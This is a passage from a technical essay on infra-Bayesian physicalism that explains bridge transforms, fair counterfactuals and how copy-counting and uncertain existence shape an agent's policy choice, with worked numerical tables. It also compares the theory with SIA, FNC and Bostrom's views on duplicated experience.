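| Two laboratories, one red and one green | Red and green | LL | Red and green |

In the second universe, both members of α have the agent go left in the red room, so the universe runs G(red). They differ on what the agent does in the green room, so the description doesn't require G(green) to run.

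The agent needs its own source code for this search. This requirement is not hard for a computer program to meet, because programmers have long used a technique called quining to write programs that can reproduce their own text.

Filan asked whether somebody still has to specify which physical situations count as which programs, since this could bring the bridge rule back in another form. Kosoy answered that the prior contains hypotheses with every kind of link between programs and physics, including none, and that evidence narrows them down. A hypothesis could also be that each physical state follows from the last by running some program T, with no mention of cameras. T's outputs would depend in places on the agent's own outputs, a mathematical fact that the agent could learn by computing. But nobody can say how many bits such a hypothesis takes until there is a simplicity prior for physicalist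 hypotheses. Kosoy thinks that one can adapt Solomonoff's prior for this, but she and Appel did not define such a prior in their original work. IBP therefore plausibly avoids the extra bits that bridge rules require, but they have not calculated how many it saves.

### Which runs does the agent answer for?

To compare policies, the agent must suppose that its program G behaves as a policy π prescribes. The naive counterfactual keeps only the possibilities in which G(h) = π(h) for every history h. Updateless decision theory suggests this counterfactual, which makes the agent responsible for every run of its program anywhere, including runs that start with false memories.

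Suppose an agent remembers testing a button and seeing a green light, which means that the button is safe. In universe A, which has weight 0.3, the test really happened. In universe B, which has weight 0.7, somebody has just started the agent's program for the first time, with a false memory of the test. Pressing the button has a loss of 0 in A and 1 in B, and leaving it alone has a loss of 0.5 in both.

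| | Press after a green light | Leave after a green light |
|---|---|---|
| Universe A | 0 | 0.5 |
| Universe B, naive counterfactual | 1 | 0.5 |
| Universe B, fair counterfactual | 1 | 1 |
| Expected loss, naive | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Expected loss, fair | 0.70 | 0.85 |

The naive agent does not press the button, although the test indicated that it was safe. The same reasoning could stop the agent from acting on any experiment, because its memory of a result can always be false. Kosoy and Appel conclude that no one could guarantee that such an agent learns anything.

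Their fair counterfactual makes the agent answer only for some histories. For a given y and α, a history h is on the list if it meets two conditions:

1. At every earlier point g in h, where the agent remembers taking action a, all the members of α agree that G(g) = a.
2. Some complete sequence of actions and observations begins with h and fits the correct outputs of the programs that the agent has run on its computer.

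The possibility then fits policy π if G(h) = π(h) for every history on the list. The first condition requires that the universe actually ran every earlier step and that the agent took the actions it remembers. The second means that the agent is not responsible for what it does after its computer has reported a wrong output. In universe B, the first condition fails because nobody ran the agent before the supposed test. The fair agent therefore treats its output there as outside its control. Whichever policy it is considering, it assumes the worst output, a press, so it presses the button.

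The first condition requires logical, not physical, continuity. Kosoy explained to Filan that an agent can sleep or undergo anaesthesia without breaking this continuity, as long as the sequence of actions and observations resumes where it stopped. The definition also does not require one machine to have run all the steps. A predictor may run the agent only at the moment of the agent's choice, and that run still counts as the agent's if the earlier steps happened somewhere, for instance in the agent's own life.

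The fair counterfactual can lead to a higher expected loss. If universe B deserves a weight of 0.7, an agent that presses the button has an expected loss of 0.70 when it could have had 0.50. Kosoy and Appel accept such losses in return for an agent that can trust its memory. They call the definition tentative and have proved only one result in its favour: whether a possibility fits a policy depends only on what the policy does after histories it could produce. For example, if a policy always tests the button, what it prescribes after not testing has no effect on which possibilities fit it.

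### From hypotheses to a choice

The agent applies the bridge transform to each hypothesis separately, then combines the results using the hypotheses' prior weights. To see why the order matters, suppose the lamp is on exactly when the program outputs 1 under one hypothesis, and exactly when it outputs 0 under another. The universe runs the program under both hypotheses. But if the agent first mixed them in equal parts, the lamp would have a 50% chance of being on whatever the output, and the program would seem not to run.

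In symbols, with ζ for the prior weights, L for the loss function and C(π) for the possibilities that fit policy π in the fair sense, the loss of a policy is

(Br(ζ ⋉ Θ) ∩ ⊤C(π))(L).

Here Br(ζ ⋉ Θ) is the weighted combination of the transformed hypotheses. The agent keeps only the members of this combination that give no weight to anything outside C(π), and the loss of π is the highest expected loss among them. The best policy is the one with the lowest loss.

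The loss function L depends on what programs output (y) and which of them run (α). It can't refer directly to physical states, because each hypothesis describes these in its own terms, and a loss defined for particles wouldn't apply to quantum fields. Kosoy told Filan that a physicalist agent that wants paperclips must therefore start from some model of physics in which paperclips make sense. It then wants the universe to run computations of that model that contain many paperclips. Such an agent sees no difference between a paperclip and a complete simulation of one. People who care about what things are made of may find this objectionable, but defining the loss this way lets the agent care about things it never observes.

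### What Kosoy and Appel proved

Kosoy and Appel say most of the case for their definition of the bridge transform comes from its mathematical properties. If you discard α after applying the transform, you get the original hypothesis back, so the transform never changes what the agent believes about physics or outputs. If you replace the physical state with a record of the facts in α and apply the transform again, you learn nothing new.

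Other results cover what happens when an agent describes the same thing in more detail, such as a room in terms of atoms instead of furniture. The agent may find that additional programs are running, but any program that was certainly running before still counts as running. If the extra detail is only random noise that depends on the furniture, the agent finds no additional programs. Small changes in a hypothesis's probabilities also change the result only slightly, but this holds only when all the sets involved are finite.

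They also checked IBP against the Cartesian theory. They took the agent's possible policies as the computational universes, and complete sequences of actions and observations as the physical states. The universe then runs the agent on exactly the histories that occur. For a selfish agent, whose loss depends only on its own history, the loss of each policy is the same in both theories.

This agreement holds when the environment reacts only to what the agent does, not to what it would have done in some other situation. The agent's computer must also report outputs correctly, and if it can run other programs, their outputs must not be linked to the agent's choices. The theories can disagree when a predictor simulates the agent in a situation that never otherwise arises. IBP treats the simulated history as one that the agent really experiences, so the simulation can affect a selfish agent's loss.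 Kosoy and Appel regard this as an artefact and expect it to be avoidable for agents that are not selfish.

The main gap is the lack of regret bounds, which limit the extra loss an agent incurs because it did not know the true hypothesis from the start. Kosoy told Filan that she and Appel had not proved any, but that simple ones should be feasible. For example, if an experiment adds almost no loss and reveals which universe the agent is in, the agent should do about as well as if it had known all along.

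Kosoy and Appel define a measure of how well a program performs, which they call its physicalist intelligence. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that a policy drawn at random from some baseline does at least as well as the program. With base-2 logarithms, a program scores 10 if only one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well. They expect that programs can have arbitrarily high scores, but have not proved it. No program can have an infinite score, so there is no obvious physicalist counterpart to AIXI.

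### Later versions and a possible alternative

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (April 2025), the main later development, introduces a "conservative" bridge transform alongside the original "liberal" one. The conservative transform starts from the members of the original that leave α as large as possible, so the universe runs a program only as far as the hypothesis requires. In the lamp example, the original transform allows any probability from 0 to 0.4 that the program is unrealised, while the conservative one allows only 0.4.

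Under the original transform, learning a program's output only narrows down the possibilities the agent already considered. The new, conservative transform loses this property. Suppose a program outputs 1 or 2, there is only one possible physical state, and the agent knows nothing about the output. The original transform leaves open whether the universe runs the program. Under the conservative transform, the agent is certain that the universe does not run it, but becomes certain that it does after learning that the output is 1. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* lists a theory of learning, including regret bounds, as the most important remaining task, and also calls for a set of requirements that only one bridge transform could meet.

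Kosoy, who now calls the theory "formal computational realism", has since proposed a criterion for a learning guarantee. She thinks no agent can be sure of learning about the physical universe in general, because some mistakes are irreversible. Under her criterion, an agent instead learns what programs output by running them on a simulator before it acts in the world. The criterion does not account for the side effects of running these programs, and the bound it requires has not yet been proved.

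*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* offers a different way to put an agent inside its own hypotheses. These hypotheses, called universes, predict the agent's actions as well as its percepts, and the approach keeps ordinary probabilities. It uses reflective oracles so that universes can contain other agents of the same kind. A reflective oracle is an idealised device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle itself. The agent's predictions converge to the truth if the true universe is among its hypotheses, whereas IBP lacks convergence results of this kind. The agent chooses by evidential decision theory, so it cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma against an identical copy.

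This makes the framework an alternative to IBP for agents that have to predict and cooperate with similar agents, but not for finding an agent in a universe described from outside. Its universes, like the hypotheses of joint AIXI, still predict one agent's sequence of actions and percepts. A universe that runs the agent in both a red room and a green room has two such sequences, so someone must choose beforehand which one to predict. A program that generates the sequence from the laws of physics also needs a bridge rule.

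## Which hypotheses end up deciding the policy?

An IBP agent compares policies by their total loss. Every hypothesis contributes to that total, but Kosoy and Appel claim that some affect the choice far more than others. A hypothesis gains influence if it makes the agent's existence likely. It typically loses influence if it predicts so many copies of the agent that everything happens whatever the agent does, because it then predicts nothing in particular. Their argument for this claim is brief and informal. The derivation and numerical examples below start from their definitions but are not theirs.

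### Prior times stake

The agent judges each policy by the worst member of one large set that combines all its hypotheses. This loss still splits into a separate contribution from each hypothesis. Every member of the combined set is a weighted mixture with one part from each hypothesis, and a mixture fits a policy only if all its parts do. The worst mixture therefore consists of the worst part from each hypothesis. If ζᵢ is the prior of hypothesis i and ℓᵢ(π) is the loss of policy π under that hypothesis alone, then

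total loss of π = ζ₁ℓ₁(π) + ζ₂ℓ₂(π) + …

When the agent compares π with another policy ρ, hypothesis i contributes ζᵢ × (ℓᵢ(π) − ℓᵢ(ρ)) to the difference. A hypothesis under which both policies have the same loss contributes nothing, however large its prior is.

The stake of a hypothesis is the difference between the worst and the best loss that any policy can bring about under it. A hypothesis can therefore contribute at most its prior times its stake to any comparison between policies. This product also limits how much the total loss can rise if the agent drops the hypothesis. If the agent drops hypothesis i and picks the best policy for the others, no policy does better on the others, and under hypothesis i the chosen policy's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by at most the stake. For example, dropping a hypothesis with a prior of 0.4 and a stake of 0.005 raises the total loss by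 at most 0.002, and dropping one with a stake of 0 does not raise it.

A hypothesis with a large product doesn't necessarily influence the choice of policy. Its stake may be large only because one policy would be disastrous under it, and the agent may already have good reasons to avoid that policy. If there are only two policies, though, the stake is exactly the difference between their losses.

### The loss of a selfish agent

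In the Cartesian setting, a selfish agent has one complete life, a sequence of actions and observations that runs to the end of the period under consideration, and its loss function assigns a number L(d) to each such life d. A universe described from outside may contain several lives, lives that stop early, or none at all. Kosoy and Appel therefore convert L into a physicalist loss:

loss = min over experienced histories h of ( max over complete lives d that begin with h of L(d) )

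A history is experienced if the universe runs all of it, from the first step to the last action, with the agent taking the actions it remembers. The formula computes the loss of each history under its worst possible continuation, then selects the history with the lowest loss.

For example, let a complete life last three days, let L be the fraction of those days that are bad, and suppose that a universe runs three diverging copies:

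| Copy | Days it experiences | Worst way to complete its life | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Good | Good, bad, bad | 2/3 |
| B | Bad, good, good | Already complete | 1/3 |
| C | Bad, bad | Bad, bad, bad | 1 |

The agent's loss is 1/3, because B is the best-off copy. Improving C's second day would not change the loss unless C ended up better off than B. If the universe ran only A, the loss would be 2/3, although A never had a bad day. Kosoy and Appel treat the end of a copy's history as its death, so death counts the same as the worst life that could have followed.

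If nothing runs the agent, it has no experienced histories, so the formula takes the minimum of an empty set, which is 1 by the usual convention for losses between 0 and 1. We get the same loss if we pretend that the agent has experienced an empty history and complete it with three bad days. IBP has to rank non-existence last because, under its monotonicity principle, running more computations can never increase the loss. For choosing a policy, it matters only that the loss is the same under every policy.

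Kosoy and Appel call this definition somewhat arbitrary. Kosoy has since explained that they could also have added up contributions from different programs, but used the minimum because it seemed less extreme.

### No copies, one copy and every observation

Suppose the agent moves its robot arm left or right and then makes one observation, which is either good, with a loss of 0, or bad, with a loss of 1. It considers three hypotheses:

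- Nothing runs the agent. This hypothesis has a prior of 0.5.
- There is one copy. It makes the good observation with probability 0.9 after moving left and 0.1 after moving right. This hypothesis has a prior of 0.1.
- The universe runs the agent on both observations, whichever way the arm moves. This hypothesis has a prior of 0.4.

Under the last hypothesis, some copy always makes the good observation, so the best-off copy has a loss of 0 after either action.

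| Hypothesis | Prior | Loss if left | Loss if right | Stake | Prior × stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No copies | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One copy | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| Every observation | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total loss | | 0.51 | 0.59 | | |

The agent moves left. The whole difference of 0.08 between the two totals comes from the one-copy hypothesis, although it has only a tenth of the prior. The no-copy hypothesis adds 0.5 to both totals, and the every-observation hypothesis adds nothing to either.

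The agent would also move left if it first used its own existence to rule out the no-copy hypothesis. The other two priors would double to 0.2 and 0.8, and the total losses would become 0.02 and 0.18. Doubling the priors would double the difference between the losses, but it wouldn't change which policy has the lower loss.

The one-copy hypothesis would decide the policy even with a prior of one in a million if the other stakes were exactly 0. But its prior times its stake would then be only 0.0000008. A hypothesis with a prior of 0.4 and a stake of 0.00001 has a product of 0.000004, five times as large, so it could reverse the choice. A hypothesis with a very small stake can therefore affect the choice unless a more probable or more sensitive hypothesis outweighs it.

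### When existence is uncertain

Suppose that under a single hypothesis the agent exists with probability p, and that if it exists, its choice can change the loss by s. With probability 1 − p the agent doesn't exist and the loss is 1 under every policy, so the stake is p × s.

In the next example, the agent is likely to exist under hypothesis A, where moving left is better, and unlikely to exist under hypothesis B, where moving right is better. If the agent exists, the better action has an expected loss of 0.1 and the worse action has an expected loss of 0.9.

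| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of existing | Loss if left | Loss if right | Prior × stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.91 | 0.216 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.112 |
| Total loss | | | 0.743 | 0.847 | |

The agent moves left, although B is more than twice as probable as A. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* similarly describes a physicalist agent as choosing its actions mainly for hypotheses in which it has influence.

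An agent that weighs hypotheses this way must not also raise their probabilities because it exists. That would count the same fact twice, much as the evidential thirder does in the Sleeping Beauty problem. In the earlier example about evolution, the stakes alone give natural selection 90 times the influence of chance assembly. If the agent first updated on its existence and then still multiplied each stake by the chance of existing, natural selection would have 8,100 times the influence.

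Observations affect the choice through the same product. Suppose hypothesis X gives the agent's single copy a 90 per cent chance of entering a red room, hypothesis Y gives it a 30 per cent chance, and the priors are equal. If the action in the red room matters equally under both, X has three times as much influence on that action. An ordinary Bayesian would reach the same ratio by updating on the red room. Kosoy told Filan that an IBP agent chooses its whole policy in advance, but that its action after a particular observation depends mostly on the hypotheses that seem more likely in that branch.

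Under Knightian uncertainty about existence, the agent judges each policy by its worst case. If hypothesis B says only that the chance of existing is between 0.2 and 0.8, the worst case is always a 0.2 chance of existing, because non-existence has the worst possible loss. B then has exactly the influence shown in the table. If the range is 0 to 1, B's stake is 0 and it has no effect on the choice of policy. How the agent represents its ignorance about its own origins therefore matters a great deal. A theory of chemistry that gives life an even chance of arising keeps half its stake, but it loses the whole stake if the agent treats that chance as completely unknown.

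### How many copies are too many?

Some hypotheses predict a definite number of copies, k, which puts them between those that predict one copy and those that predict every observation. Suppose that all k copies start out identical and move their arms the same way, and that each then makes its observation independently, with the same chances as before. The best-off copy has a loss of 1 only if every copy makes the bad observation. This happens with probability 0.1ᵏ if the copies move left and 0.9ᵏ if they move right, so the stake is 0.9ᵏ − 0.1ᵏ.

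| Copies (k) | Loss if left | Loss if right | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 10 | almost 0 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 50 | almost 0 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

By the same formula, both losses are 1 when there are no copies and close to 0 when there are very many. With that many copies, at least one is almost certain to make the good observation, even after the worse action. Adding a second copy happens to leave the stake unchanged, since it reduces both losses by 0.09.

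How many copies are too many depends on how rare the good observation is. Suppose instead that each copy has a 1 per cent chance of making it after moving left and a 0.1 per cent chance after moving right. The stake is then 0.999ᵏ − 0.99ᵏ:

| Copies (k) | Stake |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 |
| 100 | 0.54 |
| 255 | 0.70 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 |

With a single copy, the choice of action matters little, because the copy will probably make the bad observation either way. Adding copies makes the choice matter more until there are about 255, and then less. A hypothesis that predicts more copies therefore doesn't always have less influence on the policy. The choice stops mattering once there are so many copies that a good observation is practically certain under every policy.

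The number of copies would not matter if they all made the same observation. A thousand laboratories might receive their pictures from a single sensor. The best-off copy then has an expected loss of 0.1 after moving left and 0.9 after moving right, so the stake is 0.8, as it is for one copy. If there is an even chance that the laboratories share a sensor, and otherwise 50 copies observe independently, the stake is ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.005, or about 0.40. A hypothesis that predicts a large universe can therefore keep its influence if the agent's action still determines what all the copies see. This fits Kosoy and Appel's claim, which is only about hypotheses with too many copies to have predictive power.

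Establishing whether a physical theory has this problem may take some work. For example, *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* uses the bridge transform to calculate which copies of a simple agent a quantum universe runs, where the copies have different observations.

When copies diverge, the agent's choice can also matter in one room but not in another. Suppose the agent's loss is at best 0.2 in a green room, and it can choose a loss of 0.3 or 0.7 in a red room. If a single copy enters one of the rooms at random, the choice in the red room changes the expected loss by ½ × 0.4, or 0.2. If the universe runs the agent in both rooms, and the green-room copy gets its loss of 0.2, the choice in the red room changes nothing, because the red-room copy is worse off either way. An agent that considers both hypotheses, and acts well in the green room, will therefore choose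 its red-room action based only on the one-copy hypothesis.

The agent may also have Knightian uncertainty about the number of copies. If a hypothesis allows any number from 1 to 10, with the original chances of 0.9 and 0.1, the worst case for either action is a single copy, since additional copies can only lower the loss of the best-off one. The stake is then 0.8, the same as if there were certainly one copy. Kosoy made a similar point to Filan about quantum mechanics, where the worst case is that the universe runs the fewest computations. If the range includes 0, the worst case is that the agent doesn't exist, and the stake falls to 0. So a hypothesis loses influence if the minimum number of copies it allows is very large or zero, but not if only the maximum is large.

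### Losses that depend on actions

Kosoy and Appel mention an exception to the suppression of hypotheses with too many copies. If the loss depends only on what the agent does, it makes no difference that every observation occurs. Suppose that moving left has a loss of 0 and moving right a loss of 1, whatever the agent observes afterwards. With the original priors, the contributions to the total loss are:

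| Hypothesis | Prior | Contribution if left | Contribution if right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No copies | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One copy | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Every observation | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Total loss | | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The every-observation hypothesis now has four times the influence of the one-copy hypothesis, the same ratio as their priors. Under the every-observation hypothesis, the universe runs the agent on every observation, but it doesn't run copies that take every action. The copies are still identical when they act, so they all take the same action.

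Some ordinary moral views resemble such losses, which Kosoy and Appel regard as contrived. For example, someone who thinks that lying is wrong whatever its consequences has a loss that depends partly on the act itself. This need not distort the choice. If the loss depends only on actions, every hypothesis under which the agent exists ranks the actions in the same order, so it doesn't matter which hypothesis has the most influence.

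The exception can change a decision when the loss depends on both actions and observations. Suppose a bad observation has a loss of 0.9, and moving left adds 0.1 regardless of what follows. Under the one-copy hypothesis, the expected loss is 0.19 for moving left and 0.81 for moving right. Under the every-observation hypothesis, the losses are 0.1 for left and 0 for right, so moving right is better. With the original priors, the totals are 0.559 for left and 0.581 for right, and the agent still moves left. If the no-copy hypothesis instead has a prior of 0.2 and the every-observation hypothesis 0.7, the totals are 0.289 for left and 0.281 for right, and the agent moves right to avoid the fixed loss of 0.1.

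Few everyday drawbacks of an action work like this. If moving left is bad because it is tiring, the agent observes the tiredness. A universe that runs the agent on every observation also runs a copy that moves left and feels no tiredness, and this best-off copy has a loss of 0. For a selfish agent, the exception therefore applies only if the act itself increases the agent's loss, even when its experience is no worse.

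### The best copy, the average or the sum

Hypotheses with many independent copies lose their influence because of how the selfish loss combines the copies. The results would be very different if the agent averaged its copies' losses, or summed them like the Beauty who adds up her winnings. With the original chances, each copy has an expected loss of 0.1 after moving left and 0.9 after moving right. The stake is 0.8 for any number of copies if the agent averages, and 0.8k for k copies if it sums.

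| Copies (k) | Stake, best copy | Stake, average | Stake, sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.8 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.8 | 8 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.8 | 40 |

Sums can exceed 1, so they don't fit the usual scale for losses. Dividing every sum by the largest number of copies that any hypothesis predicts would fix this without changing any decision, unless some hypothesis predicts infinitely many copies.

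To see how much the rule can matter, suppose the agent considers only two hypotheses. One predicts a single copy and favours moving left, with the usual chances. The other predicts ten independent copies and reverses the chances, so that it favours moving right. The agent moves right once the prior of the ten-copy hypothesis exceeds a certain threshold:

| Rule | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Best copy | 0.70 |
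| Average | 0.50 |
| Sum | 0.09 |

An agent that averages follows whichever hypothesis is more probable. An agent that sums acts as if it had used SIA to multiply the odds of the ten-copy hypothesis by ten. An agent that uses the best-copy rule has the opposite bias, and follows the ten-copy hypothesis only if that hypothesis has more than twice the prior of its rival. If the ten-copy hypothesis has a prior of 0.6, the best-copy agent moves left and the other two move right, although all three agree about the facts and the probabilities.

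Tomasik argues that people should act as though the multiverse were enormous, since their choices would then achieve more. This conclusion fits summing, but an agent with the best-copy loss would often act as if the universe held few copies of it.

In the original version of IBP, a selfish agent could care only about its best-off copy. According to *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, this limit came from the monotonicity principle, and the newer version of the theory allows many kinds of selfish loss for an agent with several copies. Kosoy and Appel's claim about too many copies therefore may not hold for every agent in the newer version.

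However, it would hold for some of them. Suppose the agent averages or sums over the different observations its copies make, counting each observation once however many copies make it. Under the every-observation hypothesis, the good and bad observations both occur whatever the agent does, so the average is always 0.5, the sum is always 1, and the stake is 0 either way. With k independent copies, the sum is 1 if any copy makes the good observation and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is 1 − 0.9ᵏ after moving left and 1 − 0.1ᵏ after moving right, so the stake is 0.9ᵏ − 0.1ᵏ, as under the best-copy rule. The average has the same stake. In this example, then, a hypothesis with very many copies loses its influence under any of these rules if repeated observations count only once, but keeps it if the agent cares how many copies make the good observation.

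### Is it safe to ignore a hypothesis that may be true?

In the first worked example, hypotheses with nine tenths of the prior had no effect on the choice. The possibility that the agent doesn't exist affects all policies equally, so it drops out of the comparison between them. The agent's total loss of 0.51 still includes the full 0.5 for that possibility, so leaving it out of the comparison doesn't make the agent expect a better outcome. The agent is therefore not engaging in wishful thinking by assuming that it lives in a world where its actions matter.

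People reason the same way in ordinary life. Suppose a patient probably has an incurable illness but might have a curable one, and can take one of two medicines that cost the same and have no side effects. The patient should take the medicine that works better against the curable illness. The patient doesn't have to believe the illness is curable to make this choice, and is no worse off if it isn't.

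The agent can even be confident of a hypothesis that doesn't affect how it moves its arm. A loss in IBP may depend on which programs the universe runs, so an agent could care about describing the universe accurately. Suppose that, before moving its arm, it states a probability q that the universe runs it on every observation. Its loss is (1 − q)² if this is true and q² if there is only one copy. The no-copy hypothesis again adds a constant. With the original priors, the agent minimises 0.4(1 − q)² + 0.1q² by stating a probability of 0.8. It then moves its arm as if the hypothesis were false, because under that hypothesis the loss depends on the statement but not on the movement.

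Even an unselfish agent can ignore universes that don't contain it. Such a universe may contain people whose welfare the agent cares about, but if nothing there runs the agent, no physical fact depends on its program's output, so it can't help or harm them. One exception is a loss that refers directly to the outputs of programs, whether or not anything runs them. If an agent wanted its program to output "left" as a matter of pure mathematics, its choice would affect its loss even in a universe of thin gas, though it is hard to think of a reason to build such an agent.

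The argument requires that nothing runs the agent, whichever policy it follows. If someone would switch the agent off for moving right but not for moving left, the hypothesis can have a large stake. In the three-day example, an agent that has had one good day and would have two more has a loss of 2/3 if it dies now and 0 if it keeps living.

The objection is stronger against hypotheses with many copies. Suppose there are 50 independent copies with the original chances. About 5 of them should be expected to make the bad observation if they move left, and about 45 if they move right. The best-copy loss differs by only 0.005 between the two actions, so a slight advantage under another hypothesis could lead the agent to move right. By the agent's own loss, this choice is correct, because some copy will almost certainly make the good observation either way. Someone who cares about all 50 copies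 would think it a serious mistake. The disagreement is about whether 45 bad observations are worse than 5 when all the copies that make the bad observation have exactly the same history. It isn't caused by weighing hypotheses by what is at stake, since an agent that averages or sums its copies' losses would weigh them the same way and still give the 50-copy hypothesis a large influence on the choice.

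## Do identical copies count more than once?

Under the best-copy rule, extra identical copies make no difference, because the lowest of 80 equal losses is the same as any one of them. In IBP, they would make no difference under any other rule either, because a loss can depend only on what programs output and on which of those outputs the physical state determines. A thousand laboratories that feed the agent's program the same pictures determine the same facts about its output as one laboratory does, so a loss in IBP cannot add up a thousand identical lives.

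Duplicates can still matter indirectly. Kosoy told Filan that an agent might care about a program that represents a whole society. A simulated society with two identical members is a different computation from one with a single member, so the agent could prefer one to the other. Running the two-member society a second time would still add nothing.

### From two servers to one

Filan asked Kosoy to compare a universe that contains one person just like him with a universe that contains ten. Kosoy refuses to count the copies because it can be unclear how many there are. She gives the example of an AI that runs on two servers in different rooms, which looks like two copies. If someone moves the servers next to each other, there still seem to be two. But if they are replaced with a single computer that calculates every byte twice, to guard against random errors from cosmic rays, it is no longer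 clear whether there are two copies or one. Kosoy doubts that any general definition could settle such cases. She concludes that an agent with a given history either exists or doesn't, or exists with some probability.

An unclear boundary doesn't prove that there is nothing to count. Nobody can say exactly where one mountain ends and the next begins, but the Alps still contain more than one. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, also proposes a boundary for cases very like Kosoy's. He imagines a computer made of copper wires that runs a conscious mind, and someone who splits every wire lengthwise. He places the duplication at the step when insulation is slid between the halves, because drawing an imaginary plane along a wire changes nothing, and pulling apart halves that are already insulated shouldn't matter either. Before the insulation is added, current would flow from one half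 of a wire into the other if something blocked its path. Afterwards, each half could process different inputs by itself.

By this test, the two servers run two minds wherever they are located. The computer that calculates every byte twice runs only one, provided it compares the two results before moving on to the next byte. Bostrom considers a circuit like this, in which every component is duplicated and the outputs of each pair rejoin immediately. He argues that a single logic gate is far too simple to support an experience, so duplicating gates one at a time does not create a second experience. If longer stretches of the circuit run in parallel before rejoining, parts of a second stream of experience eventually appear.

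Oddly, the test implies that the insulation in the split wire doubles the amount of experience, even though no current was crossing the plane and no signal's path changes. Bostrom also accepts fractions of an experience. Suppose a computer's components follow their rules only with a certain probability, but on one occasion they all happen to do what reliable components would have done. He finds it implausible that the experience vanishes suddenly at some exact level of reliability, so he suggests that such a computer might support 0.85 of an experience, in which case three of them would support 2.55.

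IBP handles unreliable machines differently, as the total variation bound shows. Suppose a program outputs one bit, and each machine that runs it independently prints the correct bit with probability 0.9. The agent knows this but has complete Knightian uncertainty about the correct bit.

| Machines | Largest probability that the program is unrealised |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.200 |
| 3 | 0.056 |
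| 5 | 0.017 |

Extra unreliable machines can increase the certainty that the universe runs the program. But this certainty can't exceed 1, and a single machine that never makes errors already reaches 1. Kosoy's claim that one copy is as good as 80 therefore applies to reliable copies.

### Is a duplicated pain worse?

Bostrom calls his view, that two brains in identical states have two separate experiences, Duplication. He calls the opposing view, that they share one experience, Unification. His main argument for Duplication is ethical. If someone copies a brain that is in severe pain, Unification implies that the amount of pain stays the same, so suffering would be no reason to object to the copying. It also implies that torturing somebody adds no pain if an exact copy of the victim's brain state exists in another galaxy. If the universe is infinite, every possible human brain state probably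 occurs somewhere whatever we do, and Unification would then imply that nobody can cause any pain or pleasure.

In a mailing-list discussion of this last argument, a participant named Bruno called it "wishful thinking" because it rejects a view for its ethical consequences. The charge isn't entirely fair, because Bostrom holds that the dispute gets part of its meaning from its consequences for ethics and evidence. Without them, a physicalist could dismiss the dispute as a question about words. Bruno thinks ethics survives even if every experience occurs, because some histories are relatively rare and others common. But counting duplicates is the obvious way to get such frequencies, and he admits that his own way depends on an unsolved problem.

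Bostrom found only one explicit defender of Unification, the philosopher Arnold Zuboff. Zuboff imagined two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, with the same sensory inputs. A surgeon swaps small matching parts between them until all the matter has changed places. If you were one of these brains, you would end up on the other side, though there was no moment when you crossed the table. Zuboff concluded that you were on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that this is a puzzle about personal identity. There are two working brains throughout the operation, and Duplication is only the claim that each has its own experience.

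IBP is a theory of choice and doesn't cover how many experiences there are, but an IBP agent acts as if Unification were true. An exact copy of a brain runs no new program, so the agent has no objection to making one. In the original theory, an agent couldn't even prefer that a painful computation not run. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes that restriction, but a computation still counts as existing if it runs anywhere in the universe, in any way. An agent in the newer theory can therefore object to a painful computation being run at all, but has no objection to a second run if the first happens anyway.

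This rarely matters for humans, since a brain and its copy would receive slightly different inputs and diverge almost at once, but it could matter for simulated minds. *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* describes a case in which you and all other humans live in a deterministic simulation, and 100 identical copies of it run in different parts of the universe without communicating. Suppose you must choose between switching off 99 of them for certain and taking a 99 per cent risk of switching off all 100. The expected number of surviving copies is one either way, so someone who counts copies may be indifferent. An IBP agent that wants the simulation to continue prefers the first option, because one running copy is enough and the second option will almost certainly leave none. The IBP answer seems at least as reasonable as the copy-counting answer here, but not in the case of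 the copied pain.

### How does this compare with SIA and FNC?

SIA gives Filan's universe of ten people ten times the weight if all ten are in his situation. Filan and Kosoy agreed that IBP does not give it this extra weight. They did not discuss FNC, which is closer to IBP than SIA is because it depends only on whether at least one observer has your exact memories. The comparison below follows from the definitions, but Kosoy, Appel and Neal did not make it.

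Suppose a hypothesis describes N places, and each has an independent chance ε of running the agent on a certain history. Suppose also that nothing runs the agent on any other history, that every run has the same outcome, and that the agent's choice changes its loss by s if it exists. The stake is then s × (1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ). FNC multiplies the prior by the same expression in brackets, so an FNC reasoner who minimises expected loss makes the same choices as the IBP agent. SIA multiplies the prior by the expected number of copies, εN. If theory A has one such place and theory B has ten, and their priors are equal, B's advantage over A is as follows:

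| ε | IBP (influence) | FNC (probability) | SIA (probability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.96 | 9.96 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

Like FNC, IBP therefore agrees with SIA only when copies are rare.

IBP and FNC stop agreeing when copies diverge. For example, one hypothesis might put a single copy in a red or a blue room at random, while another puts a copy in each. After seeing red, an FNC reasoner doubles the odds of the second hypothesis, because it guarantees that a copy sees red. A selfish IBP agent may ignore the second hypothesis when it acts in the red room, as in the earlier example with red and green rooms.

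### Sleeping Beauty without a probability

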